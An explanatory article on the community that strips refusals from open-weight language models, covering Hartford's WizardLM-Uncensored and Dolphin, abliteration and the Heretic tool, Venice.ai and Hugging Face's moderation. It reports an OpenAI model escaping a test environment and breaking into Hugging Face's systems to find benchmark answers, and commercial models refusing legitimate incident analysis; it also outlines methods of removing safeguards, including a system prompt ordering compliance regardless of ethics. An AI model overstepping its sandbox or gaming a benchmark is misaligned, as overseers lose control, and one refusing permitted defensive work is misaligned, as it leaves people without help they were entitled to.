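# Uncensored open models: the community that removes refusals from language models

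## WizardLM-Uncensored and Eric Hartford's argument for models without refusals

The community that makes uncensored models uses the term for language models altered so that they seldom or never refuse a request. Developers have published such models since 2023, mostly on Hugging Face, a New York company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. They start with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately and change how it behaves. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's weights, so its users can only send in text and read the reply.

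Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was an early producer of uncensored models. He wrote down his reasons, which defenders of the practice still tend to give.

### How open models picked up refusals

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that base versions of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, often failed to follow instructions. Developers fix this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of selected examples. Each example pairs an instruction with an answer, and the model learns to answer in the same manner.

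If some of the answers a model is trained on are refusals, meaning they decline the request, the model learns to refuse too. Good examples are expensive to write by hand, so the people who built open assistants on LLaMA in early 2023 mostly collected their answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests. Their models learned to refuse from these answers, "like a big brother teaching little brother," as Hartford put it in his essay *Uncensored Models*. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on growing amounts of ChatGPT output. The more they used, the less toxic the models' text became, because the models learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does.

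WizardLM was one of these assistants. *WizardLM* (2023) used a language model to rewrite simple instructions, step by step, into more complicated ones, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the results. Some of the resulting exercises were strange. In one that Hartford reproduces, the model must imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of five quotations about success, using the last letter of each. The answer in the training data is a refusal, on the grounds that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, including espionage.

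This is a word game that can't be solved, because the message has thirteen letters and there are only five quotations. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sort refusals into tasks a model cannot do and tasks it should not do. The model should have said that it could not solve the spy puzzle, but it refused as if the task were one it should not do. A model trained on enough answers like this one may well learn to refuse prompts that contain the word "spy."

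### The 2023 releases

Hartford's May 2023 essay lists four models: WizardLM-Uncensored with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, from the related Vicuna family, with 13 billion. He removed refusals and answers he judged biased from the training data and otherwise repeated the original training. He credits earlier community work that removed the same kinds of answers from Vicuna's data.

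The description of Hartford's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, which he now publishes under the name Quixi AI, gives the purpose as a WizardLM without built-in alignment, so that others can add alignment "of any sort" separately. By alignment Hartford means roughly the refusals, moralising and slant that a developer trains in, which is narrower than the usual sense of making an AI system pursue what people intend. A notice warns that the model has no guardrails, that users are as responsible for what they do with it as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car, and that publishing the model's output counts as publishing it oneself. The same notice appears on *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored HF*, a smaller relative. The notice assigns blame but does not protect anyone a careless or malicious user might hurt.

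Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as how to make a bomb or methamphetamine. Later in 2023, he told 404 Media for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that he did not oppose alignment but wanted whoever runs the service to control it. So the disagreement is over who should add refusals, and whether a model should be distributed without any.

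### Whose values?

Hartford first argues that American popular culture is not the only culture. He thinks ChatGPT reflects that culture, American law and a progressive political slant, and he links to pieces from Brookings, Fox News, the New York Post and The Decoder as evidence of the slant. He writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that there is no single correct alignment. Even if there were one, he sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's.

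Hartford has a point that there is no agreed standard. Von Recum and colleagues quote an influential early paper on harmless assistants, which acknowledges that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. They also note that the big laboratories have mostly kept their detailed rules and training data private. Users in places such as Jakarta or Warsaw had no say in these rules and can't read them.

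However, the argument supports removing far fewer refusals than uncensored models remove. Christians and Muslims may well want different answers about marriage, but religious and political differences don't clearly call for different answers to a request for bomb-making instructions. An uncensored model drops both kinds of refusal.

A reader commenting under the essay granted that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer and whether he would just be giving the model his own bias in another direction. The essay offers no criterion for bias. Refusals tend to share stock phrases, but calling an answer biased requires some view of what an unbiased one would look like, and that view has to come from the person deleting the answers.

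A model can still express opinions after its refusals are removed. The 404 Media reporter asked several models why some races have lower IQs than others. ChatGPT refused to answer. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored's answer described the topic as controversial, then claimed there was "some evidence" for the claim, while the answer from Dolphin, Hartford's next project, was that scientific research does not support it. These are single conversations, so they don't establish much about either model. But two uncensored models from the same producer gave opposite answers to a loaded question, which counts somewhat against the idea that removing OpenAI's values leaves a model with none until users add their own.

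### Refusals that block legitimate work

Hartford's next complaint is that assistants refuse legitimate requests. Novelists write about murder and torture (he cites *Game of Thrones*), and many assistants would not help them. He also argues that erotic roleplay is legal, and that wanting to know how a bomb works, out of curiosity, is different from building one.

Hartford's models soon had a use in safety research. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests for testing whether models can withstand manipulation. Von Recum and colleagues report that its makers generated its 500 instructions with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored. A model that refuses to write harmful requests would be poorly suited to that task.

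Professionals have since complained repeatedly about refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that current models refuse many legitimate military queries, especially about violence, terrorism and weapons technology. Helton (2026) describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how he triggered the cybersecurity restrictions of Anthropic's coding assistant by asking about new configuration options in Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to software. Both accounts come from people who would benefit from fewer refusals and who judge for themselves which requests are legitimate, though Helton's request seems harmless.

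The most consequential case happened at Hugging Face itself. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a benchmark, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this failed at first because the analysis meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work, Forlini reports. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline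 of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own machines. It did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left those machines.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded from this that defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions," in a post quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) used the episode as the basis for a guide to help security teams run their own open model. The official disclosure more cautiously recommends keeping a capable local model ready and adds that the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

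The episode is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, and that a local model with fewer refusals is worth having. But it supports Hartford's practice of removing refusals only indirectly. Hugging Face used a compressed version of the ordinary GLM-5.2 release, which did the work even though nobody had removed its refusals. If GLM-5.2 had refused too, an altered copy would have been the obvious thing to try. One benefit of using a local model, keeping the data in-house, had nothing to do with refusals.

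A rival remedy is to check who is asking. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack, and Anthropic had already launched a Cyber Verification Program that spring. Laboratories have a reason to prefer this to loosening the rules for everybody, because AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into helping by posing as defenders. In the same report, Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, counters that if capable models remain available to attackers anyway, restricting honest defenders only puts them at a disadvantage. Vetting probably works well enough for a company with a security department and time to apply, but it does nothing for the novelist, and it's hard to imagine a verification programme for people who are merely curious.

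### Toasters, knives and other people

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. He compares the model to his toaster, which toasts when he wants, and his knife, which cuts what he wants. He doesn't see why a model on his own machine should be allowed to argue with him.

This seems right for much of what people do with these models. Somebody who writes violent or erotic fiction at home, only for themselves, affects nobody else, and a company on another continent has a weak claim to stop them. The comparison is weaker when other people are affected. Car owners need licences and must obey speed limits, because cars kill people who never agreed to the risk. The notice on the WizardLM release adds a gun to the list of comparable objects, but many people think that owning a gun should come with conditions.

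Third parties were what worried critics at the time. The First Amendment Coalition, summarising a New York Times report of July 2023, lists fears that unrestricted chatbots would add to child sexual abuse material, hate and lies online. It also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus on how easily someone could retrain such a chatbot to push one chosen story in endless variations. The people in the pictures, and the readers of the lies, are not the ones who own the computer. (How often any of this has happened is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

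Andrew Ng (2026) revived the tool comparison in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, after the Hugging Face intrusion, using a hammer instead of the toaster. Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that whether a hammer helps or harms depends more on responsible use than on how it was made. But he accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions for hurting people. Hartford goes much further and wants a model's owner to be able to overrule its refusals.

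Ownership also justifies only part of what Hartford did. It may entitle him to alter the model on his own computer, but it doesn't justify publishing the altered model for millions of strangers to use on theirs. To defend publication, he relies on the responsibility notice and on his claim to 404 Media that the information is already in the base model. Gudibande and colleagues would largely agree with that claim, since they found that fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mostly teaches a model to bring out what it has. But their finding also counts against him. It is hard to get information quickly from a base model that barely follows instructions, and instruction training without refusals turns the same knowledge into plain answers.

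### Composable alignment

Hartford's last argument is for what he calls composable alignment, in which a model comes without refusals and each group adds its own values on top. The examples he gave 404 Media were Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A. He says this requires starting from an instruction-following model with no alignment in it, since otherwise there is no neutral base.

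Such a starting point already existed, since anyone could download LLaMA, a base model with no refusal training. Hartford asks for an *instruct* model, which partly answers this objection because base LLaMA was bad at following instructions. He claims that a ready-made one is necessary, but it only saves each group a costly training run. Hartford himself started from base LLaMA and a filtered set of examples. A Catholic charity with some technical help could have done the same, with its own refusals in the set from the beginning.

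*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that newer pretrained models with no chat training refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models (both refused 3% of harmless ones). The paper reports a different pattern in the first LLaMA, whose training data predates ChatGPT's release and so cannot contain its answers. This suggests that the web has since filled up with chatbot text, including refusals, and that base models now learn some of the habit before anyone fine-tunes them. If so, developers can no longer assume, as they could in early 2023, that a base model is free of learned refusals. Hartford's method of filtering the fine-tuning examples would then be less effective than it was. Later producers have often edited the weights directly instead, a technique they call abliteration.

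Nothing in the scheme ensures that the second step happens. Disney will certainly add its own rules before it offers a chatbot to children, but a person who downloads WizardLM-Uncensored to a laptop has no service provider to add rules and gets the model as released.

### The rebuttal from GPT-4

Soon after the essay, Hartford asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain why he was wrong. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he writes that he expected the model to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accuses of "shrill demagoguery."

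The reply argued that people could use a model without constraints to harass others or spread misinformation, and that if every interest group deserves a model, hate groups do too. It also said that a compliant answer may still be inaccurate, and that AI needs some form of accountability that toasters don't because it affects a whole society. Finally, it argued that filtering a dataset cannot settle ethical questions that call for wider public and legal debate.

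The hate-group objection is the strongest because it relies only on Hartford's own premises. He wrote that *every* demographic and interest group deserves its model, and he gave no test for excluding one. The objection about accuracy deserves more attention than it usually gets. Von Recum and colleagues consider refusals important for reducing hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, and a filter that removes "I can't know that" along with "I won't help with that" could leave a model more likely to make things up.

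Hartford then asked GPT-4 to argue the opposite case. It answered that society should educate users and punish misuse rather than restrict the technology, and that the police can deal with extremists. It added that helpfulness is subjective and that too much regulation could stifle innovation. Society doesn't ban driving just because some people drive badly, it said, but sets rules and holds drivers to them. The reliance on law enforcement is the weak part of this argument, because when a model runs on a private computer, no provider has a record for the police to request. The driving comparison also supports more regulation than Hartford might like, because drivers must pass a test first.

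Hartford didn't reply to the five points himself. He wrote that both sides had some validity and that his argument was "stronger and, of course, correct," but he didn't explain why. A model can't settle which side is right if it will argue either one on request.

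## Dolphin and the sale of uncensored models

Hartford started Dolphin about two months after WizardLM-Uncensored. He intended each deployer to add their own rules to the model, as composable alignment requires. Developers now use Dolphin more than any other model family in applications that run on uncensored models. The company Venice.ai has commissioned a version to sell to its customers.

### From a copied dataset to a range of products

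Hartford (2023) announced the project in *Dolphin* on 2 July 2023. Microsoft researchers had just described Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers. Hartford guessed that Microsoft would publish the model but keep the training data private, so he and a group of open-source engineers made their own version of the data, with about a million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. They filtered it the same way Hartford had filtered WizardLM's data. Each user could then add a "personalized alignment LoRA," a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. A sponsor, chirper.ai, gave money.

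Making a LoRA takes training examples and some skill. Later versions of Dolphin rely instead on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the deployer places before the conversation.

The first Dolphin model used Meta's LLaMA, whose licence excluded commercial use. In *dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford describes adding conversations meant to teach empathy, so that the model could give personal advice and "care about your feelings." The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model on a Friday in December 2023, and Hartford recalls in *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b* that training of a Dolphin version started the next day, with extra programming data. The company Convai sponsored the training of a smaller version, which Hartford and Fernandes describe in *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2* as based on a Microsoft model.

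By version 3.0, Dolphin's makers were addressing businesses. *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, by Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury, makes four complaints about the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: they control the system prompt, change or withdraw models that customers depend on, impose one alignment on every application, and can read customers' queries. Only the complaint about alignment concerns refusals. A business could avoid the other three problems by running Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 on its own machines, so those complaints are arguments for open-weight models in general.

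Sponsors supplied most of what version 3.0 needed. Crusoe Cloud, Akash and Lazarus provided processors, and Cerebras provided a service for labelling data. The makers also thank the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for a grant that made the first Dolphin possible. In *The With Programming Language*, Hartford (2026) still introduces himself as Dolphin's creator, although he is now building a programming language. In a January 2026 post, he described working "without VC funding or corporate backing." The list of sponsors suggests this is an exaggeration, although grants and lent processors aren't investments.

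Hartford's group, now called Quixi AI, sends visitors who want Dolphin to a separate account, dphn. Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision* describes the current range, which includes the X1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and S1, which lets users choose a level of alignment with each request. The smaller X1 started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, according to a hosting company's listing, *Dolphin-X1-8B* (2025). The X1 team therefore trained the refusals out of an existing assistant, whereas Hartford had started with a base model in 2023.

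Dolphin's funding is changing too. Its makers are building a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency called POD to run models on their idle gaming computers. They designed it partly to host models that ordinary hosting companies might reject. The network had earned no revenue by May 2026, according to *Why Dolphin is the most asymmetric bet in decentralized inference* (2026), an anonymous article promoting the token.

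### What a system prompt can enforce

In Hartford's scheme, Disney or a Catholic charity would now put its values in the system prompt. In a harmless example from Hartford and colleagues, the deployer tells Dolphin to write code only in the language Go, and the model should do so even if a user asks for Python.

Such a rule is only text that the software places ahead of the user's message. The model processes both together, and its training makes it likely to follow the rule, but no separate program checks the reply. The makers promise only that the model "will try its best" to follow its instructions.

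If a company runs Dolphin on its own server, users can't delete the company's rules, but they can try to persuade the model to ignore them. *A Closer Look at System Message Robustness* describes models departing from their system prompts both under deliberate attack and by mistake on innocent questions. *SysBench* tests for the same weakness, covering broken constraints, misjudged instructions and behaviour that becomes unstable over several turns of conversation. Neither study is about Dolphin. The scores published with Dolphin 3.0 include 76% on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as a word limit. That is some evidence that the model follows instructions, but IFEval doesn't test whether it would keep to a ban on self-harm advice while a teenager argues with it, which someone deploying a public chatbot needs to know.

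A failed rule also matters more with Dolphin than with an ordinary assistant. If a company's rule fails on Llama, the refusals that Meta trained into the model may still stop a dangerous answer, but Dolphin's makers deliberately removed that safeguard. On the page for the first model, also titled *Dolphin*, Hartford advised people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it as a service, because it would comply even with unethical requests.

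Someone who runs Dolphin at home is both the deployer and the user. They can leave rules out of the system prompt or delete them later, so the prompt can't restrict them.

They can also use the system prompt to make the model less restrained, as Hartford did. He had filtered refusals out of the training data for the Mixtral version, but for the fullest effect he also wrote a system prompt ordering the model to comply regardless of a request's ethics or legality, which he reported made a large difference. When a reader complained that the model still wouldn't explain how to get away with killing someone, Hartford answered that the base model still had its own "opinions" and that the reader had to use a system prompt. The system prompt was supposed to hold each group's values, but it was also used to remove the refusals that remained after training.

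Much like Dolphin, Mozilla Builders' *SystemChat* project aims to put safety and alignment in users' hands by training models to obey system prompts better. This will help a school that wants to rule out certain topics, but it will also help a user who wants to forbid the model to refuse. It's hard to see how to get one use without the other. Obedience can also go too far for Dolphin's makers, who retrained a Llama 3 version in May 2024 partly because its predecessor relied too heavily on the system prompt, according to the listing for *dolphin-2.9.1-llama-3-70b* (2024).

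### How Dolphin spread

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 499 (about 30%) rely on Dolphin.

The researchers credit this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Its registry of ready-made models includes Dolphin by default, and a developer can add any model in the registry to an application with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The researchers give Hartford's large output as a secondary reason. Dolphin's share is therefore better evidence of how easy it is to install than of how many developers compared uncensored models and preferred it, let alone how many agree with Hartford.

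The count relies on an AI classifier whose decisions nobody checked against human judgments. It may also include projects that only their creators use. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each. Downloads suggest a bigger audience, and Ollama counted about 769,000 for *dolphin-mixtral* alone.

The default system prompt in Ollama's copy only identifies the model as Dolphin, a helpful assistant. Developers have to add any further rules themselves, and they have added very different ones. 10a Labs describes one developer who built two hacking tools on a Mixtral version of Dolphin, one of them advertised as a malware generator. The researchers found that the malicious part of tools like these came from the developer's prompts, connected tools and design, with no further change to the model. This is technically composable alignment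 too, since the developer added their own purposes to a model without refusals.

### Venice.ai's commission

Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also wanted a model that would hardly ever refuse, and 10a Labs reports that it commissioned Dolphin's creator to adapt a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model through fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights. The resulting model is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition.

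Venice reports that this model refuses 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. *New privacy focused provider drop* (2025), an announcement from the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, repeats all three figures. The anonymous article promoting Dolphin's token says Venice's test had 45 questions. Its author has an interest in the project, but the percentages are consistent with that number, since one refusal in 45 is 2.2%, 32 refusals are 71%, and 29 are 64%. The advertised 2.2% rate therefore probably rests on a single refused question.

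Another test found a higher refusal rate. A volunteer altered the Venice Edition again to make it refuse even less, and the listing for *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) reports 10 refusals in 100 requests before the change and 6 after. The results don't clearly contradict each other, because the samples are small and the questions differed, but "2.2%" is much less precise than it sounds. dphn's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano* reports that a newer model answered 100% of the questions in the makers' own test. That test counts only whether the model answered, so a model can score 100% and still give bad answers.

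Venice charges for a model that people can also get for free. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists it at $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $0.90 per million output tokens. According to 10a Labs, volunteers have made 73 repackaged copies for people to run themselves. Customers pay to avoid the trouble of running the model, and perhaps the cost of a suitable computer. The researchers also found 77 GitHub projects that use either Venice's paid service or the model.

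A second joint project, dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, builds on the Venice Edition. Its makers say that it became the default model for all Venice users and that a company called Targon supplied the eight processors used to train it. Dolphin says Venice has more than a million users, who send about 60,000 prompts an hour. The anonymous article adds that Venice's founder, Erik Voorhees, has invested in Dolphin.

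Venice is an awkward case for Hartford's theory. Dolphin's whitepaper repeats, almost word for word, his 2023 concession that public-facing chatbots should resist dangerous questions. It also lists, first among the project's achievements, supplying the uncensored model for everyone on Venice, a public-facing chatbot with over a million users. Composable alignment allows this because it leaves the choice to whoever runs the service, and Venice chose to have almost no refusals. This seems to me a more serious problem for the idea than a home user deleting a rule, because Venice was in a position to add some values and instead wanted a model without them.

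### Other products sold under the same name

Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announces versions of two Chinese models with their political censorship removed. The company says the original models steer users away from full answers on politically sensitive topics and "toward a state-approved narrative." It says it identified and removed the weights responsible while keeping the refusals of harmful requests. It sells the modified models to customers including journalists and policy researchers, for private deployment or over the internet. The political steering is censorship in the everyday sense, and removing it answers Hartford's complaint about one culture's politics without making the models give bomb-making instructions.

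Multiverse reports that, in its own tests, accuracy stayed within one to three points of the original GLM 5.1 on most benchmarks, with a larger drop, from 42 to 38, on a test of command-line work. To measure censorship, it used a mixture of Chinese political questions, other sensitive questions and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. It says its altered models moved towards the response rates of models that are "uncensored by default," such as Mistral-Small-3.1, a close relative of the model Venice had altered because it refused too much. The ordinary Mistral model could therefore satisfy a customer who wants frank answers about Chinese politics, but a Venice customer who bought Multiverse's version would still run into refusals.

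The service abliteration.ai hosts models with the refusals removed, most recently GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same Chinese family. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, AI researchers and defence contractors as intended customers. The company also sells software called the Policy Gateway, which applies a policy written by the customer to every request. The software can allow, refuse, rewrite or escalate a request, or remove private details from it, and it records the reason. In the company's demonstration, a request for help harassing a coworker is refused because the customer's policy forbids it, while a security team whose policy allows it gets working attack code.

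The gateway is closer to what Hartford described than Dolphin's system prompt is. It sits outside the model, so an employee can't get past it just by persuading the model to ignore its instructions. It also gives an employer a record of what staff asked for, which a copy of Dolphin on a laptop does not. But because the customer writes the policy, the gateway may restrain a bank's employees very well and still do much less to stop a customer who wants the attack code for themselves and writes a policy that allows it.

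## Hugging Face and the mass supply of uncensored models

To make an uncensored model in 2023, Hartford needed a filtered dataset, powerful processors and a working knowledge of training. Since late 2025, a free program has been able to remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. Hugging Face now hosts thousands of the resulting models, along with many more copies that volunteers have compressed to run on ordinary computers.

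### How a skilled hobby became mass production

By 2024, cost was no longer the main obstacle to removing a model's safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. But the work still required someone who knew how to train a model or examine its internals.

Abliteration finds the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals and edits the weights so that the model no longer produces it. The method builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's machinery could determine whether it refused, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, which automates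 the process so that people can use it without understanding what it does.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a paper by researchers at 10a Labs, compares how many original uncensored models were published on Hugging Face before and after Heretic's release. Producers published about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

Heretic probably didn't cause all of that rise. In November 2025, its first month, it was used for 132 models, or 55.5% of the total. Roughly 106 were made in other ways, which is already more than the earlier average. Sokhansanj also found that monthly releases were climbing quickly in the second half of 2024, growth that the 22-month average doesn't show. However, 10a Labs couldn't identify the tool used for 38% of the originals, so Heretic's real share may be higher than recorded.

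The number of producers grew from about 640 to at least 1,055 after Heretic's release. The tool also seems to have encouraged people to keep publishing models. Between 69% and 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods published one model and stopped, compared with 49% of Heretic users. One Heretic user altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

### Originals and copies

10a Labs looked at Hugging Face repositories (the pages where users publish models and data) created between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these into categories and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions, so the totals are estimates.

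The researchers counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Most people who make the copies don't make originals, and only 24% of those who make originals also redistribute models.

Redistributed copies matter because many home computers don't have enough memory for the original models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A redistributor can round the parameters to 4 bits each, which shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes with some loss of accuracy. More than half of the repositories Sokhansanj found use a file format designed for consumer hardware.

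Original uncensored models come from many producers, 61% of whom have published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three redistributors making 52% of all the copies. The largest made 2,905 of them, using a partly automated system that takes requests from the public. The third-largest describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so there may be fewer than three independent operations. This third redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, but only 364 of them appear among the uncensored copies.

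### What a takedown would remove

One producer in the study had published 192 uncensored models, from which other accounts had made about 1,800 copies. If Hugging Face deleted that producer's account, the copies would stay up, so more than 90% of these repositories would remain. Someone looking for one of the models might not notice the deletion, since most home users would want a compressed copy rather than the original.

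Removing the three largest redistributors from Hugging Face would delete about 4,200 copies at once, which is why 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. But about 3,960 other copies would remain, as would the originals, from which anyone could make new copies. The figures count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same model, so removing half of the copies would make fewer than half of the models unavailable, perhaps far fewer.

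After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The researchers report that other copies of those models are still circulating.

Hugging Face also has no control over other sites. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

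Action against producers may achieve more than the copy counts suggest. 10a Labs argues that a model isn't available to application developers at scale until somebody has compressed it, but Sokhansanj found that uncompressed versions were the most downloaded, although that category is rough because it includes any repository without a compression label. If many people do download the originals, deleting them would inconvenience more users than the 192-to-1,800 ratio implies. It would also remove the source for future copies.

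### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for uncensored models range from about 3,500 to nearly 12,000. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, gives a figure for abliterated models only, while Stokel-Walker's figure covers models with any of three labels.

| Source | Data up to | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
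| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Originals, copies, merged models and models that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Originals and copies matching uncensoring or roleplay terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals and compressed copies | 11,635 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
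| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

The totals differ mostly because some include copies of models. The 10a Labs total is the smallest when it covers only originals and the largest when it includes copies. Sokhansanj also counted copies, and a single redistributor accounts for 18.5% of the repositories he counted.

The results also depend on the search terms. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay," which would catch models built for interactive fiction whether or not anyone had removed their refusals. Lin and colleagues searched for words such as "NSFW" and "lewd." They then trained a classifier based partly on each model's ancestry, such as whether its maker had started from a model or dataset already known to be uncensored. They tested 84 of the models it flagged and judged all of them uncensored.

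Lin and colleagues use "uncensored" for any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, at nearly 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from Mistral with nothing removed. By this definition, the LLaMA that Hartford started from would probably count as uncensored before he modified it. Their total is useful for estimating how many models will answer harmful requests, but much less useful for estimating how many people have set out to remove refusals.

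According to NPR, the number of abliterated models rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. Part of the increase came from producers changing their method, so uncensored models as a whole didn't necessarily become ten times as common. In 2024 many producers were still removing refusals through fine-tuning, as Hartford had, and the count of 600 doesn't include those models.

All of these totals are small compared with the whole site. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so even the largest count is about 0.4% of them. The 43 million downloads Sokhansanj recorded for all his repositories together were only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular Qwen model from Alibaba. One person can also account for several downloads, since someone who runs a model on a new machine may have to download it again.

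### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy doesn't ban uncensored models by name. According to a copy on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Such content is "subject to immediate action," and the company can delete it or close the uploader's account.

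Most of the difficulty comes from the word "designed." Someone who removes a model's refusals so that they can write crime novels with it hasn't designed it to break into computers, even though it might help with that too. A producer who advertises a model for cyberattacks has a much weaker claim that it wasn't designed for them. But the two could upload the same weights, and a rule about purpose would treat them differently because of what they wrote on the model's page.

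Another clause, in the version archived as ConductAtlas' *hugging face content policy*, looks harder to satisfy. It requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. It applies to what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, and removing all refusals seems to increase that risk. However, ConductAtlas lists the requirement under Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

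ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a clause in Hugging Face's policy that lets the company moderate other material if advances in AI create new risks. Hugging Face could therefore restrict abliterated models without rewriting the policy.

The company's stated principles give it little guidance on whether to do so. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the central value and applies it to what users see and how people's identities are represented. This works well for sexual images and impersonation but is less helpful for text models, because a person who agrees to whatever an uncensored model might write can use it to attack the computer of someone who never agreed.

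### How Hugging Face has applied its policy

Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face acts on an uncensored model only after a user reports it. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion, which may deter people who don't want to accuse an uploader openly.

Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the uncensored models as violating its policy, because their pages carried a "Not For All Audiences" label. They seem to have misread the label. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it helps people avoid violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. Uploaders can add it themselves. The 16.5% may reflect producers warning their audience, so it isn't good evidence of enforcement.

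In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other altered models on the site in November, including another GLM-5.3 without refusals. Other creators' models that were openly marketed for cyberattacks also remained. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the rest.

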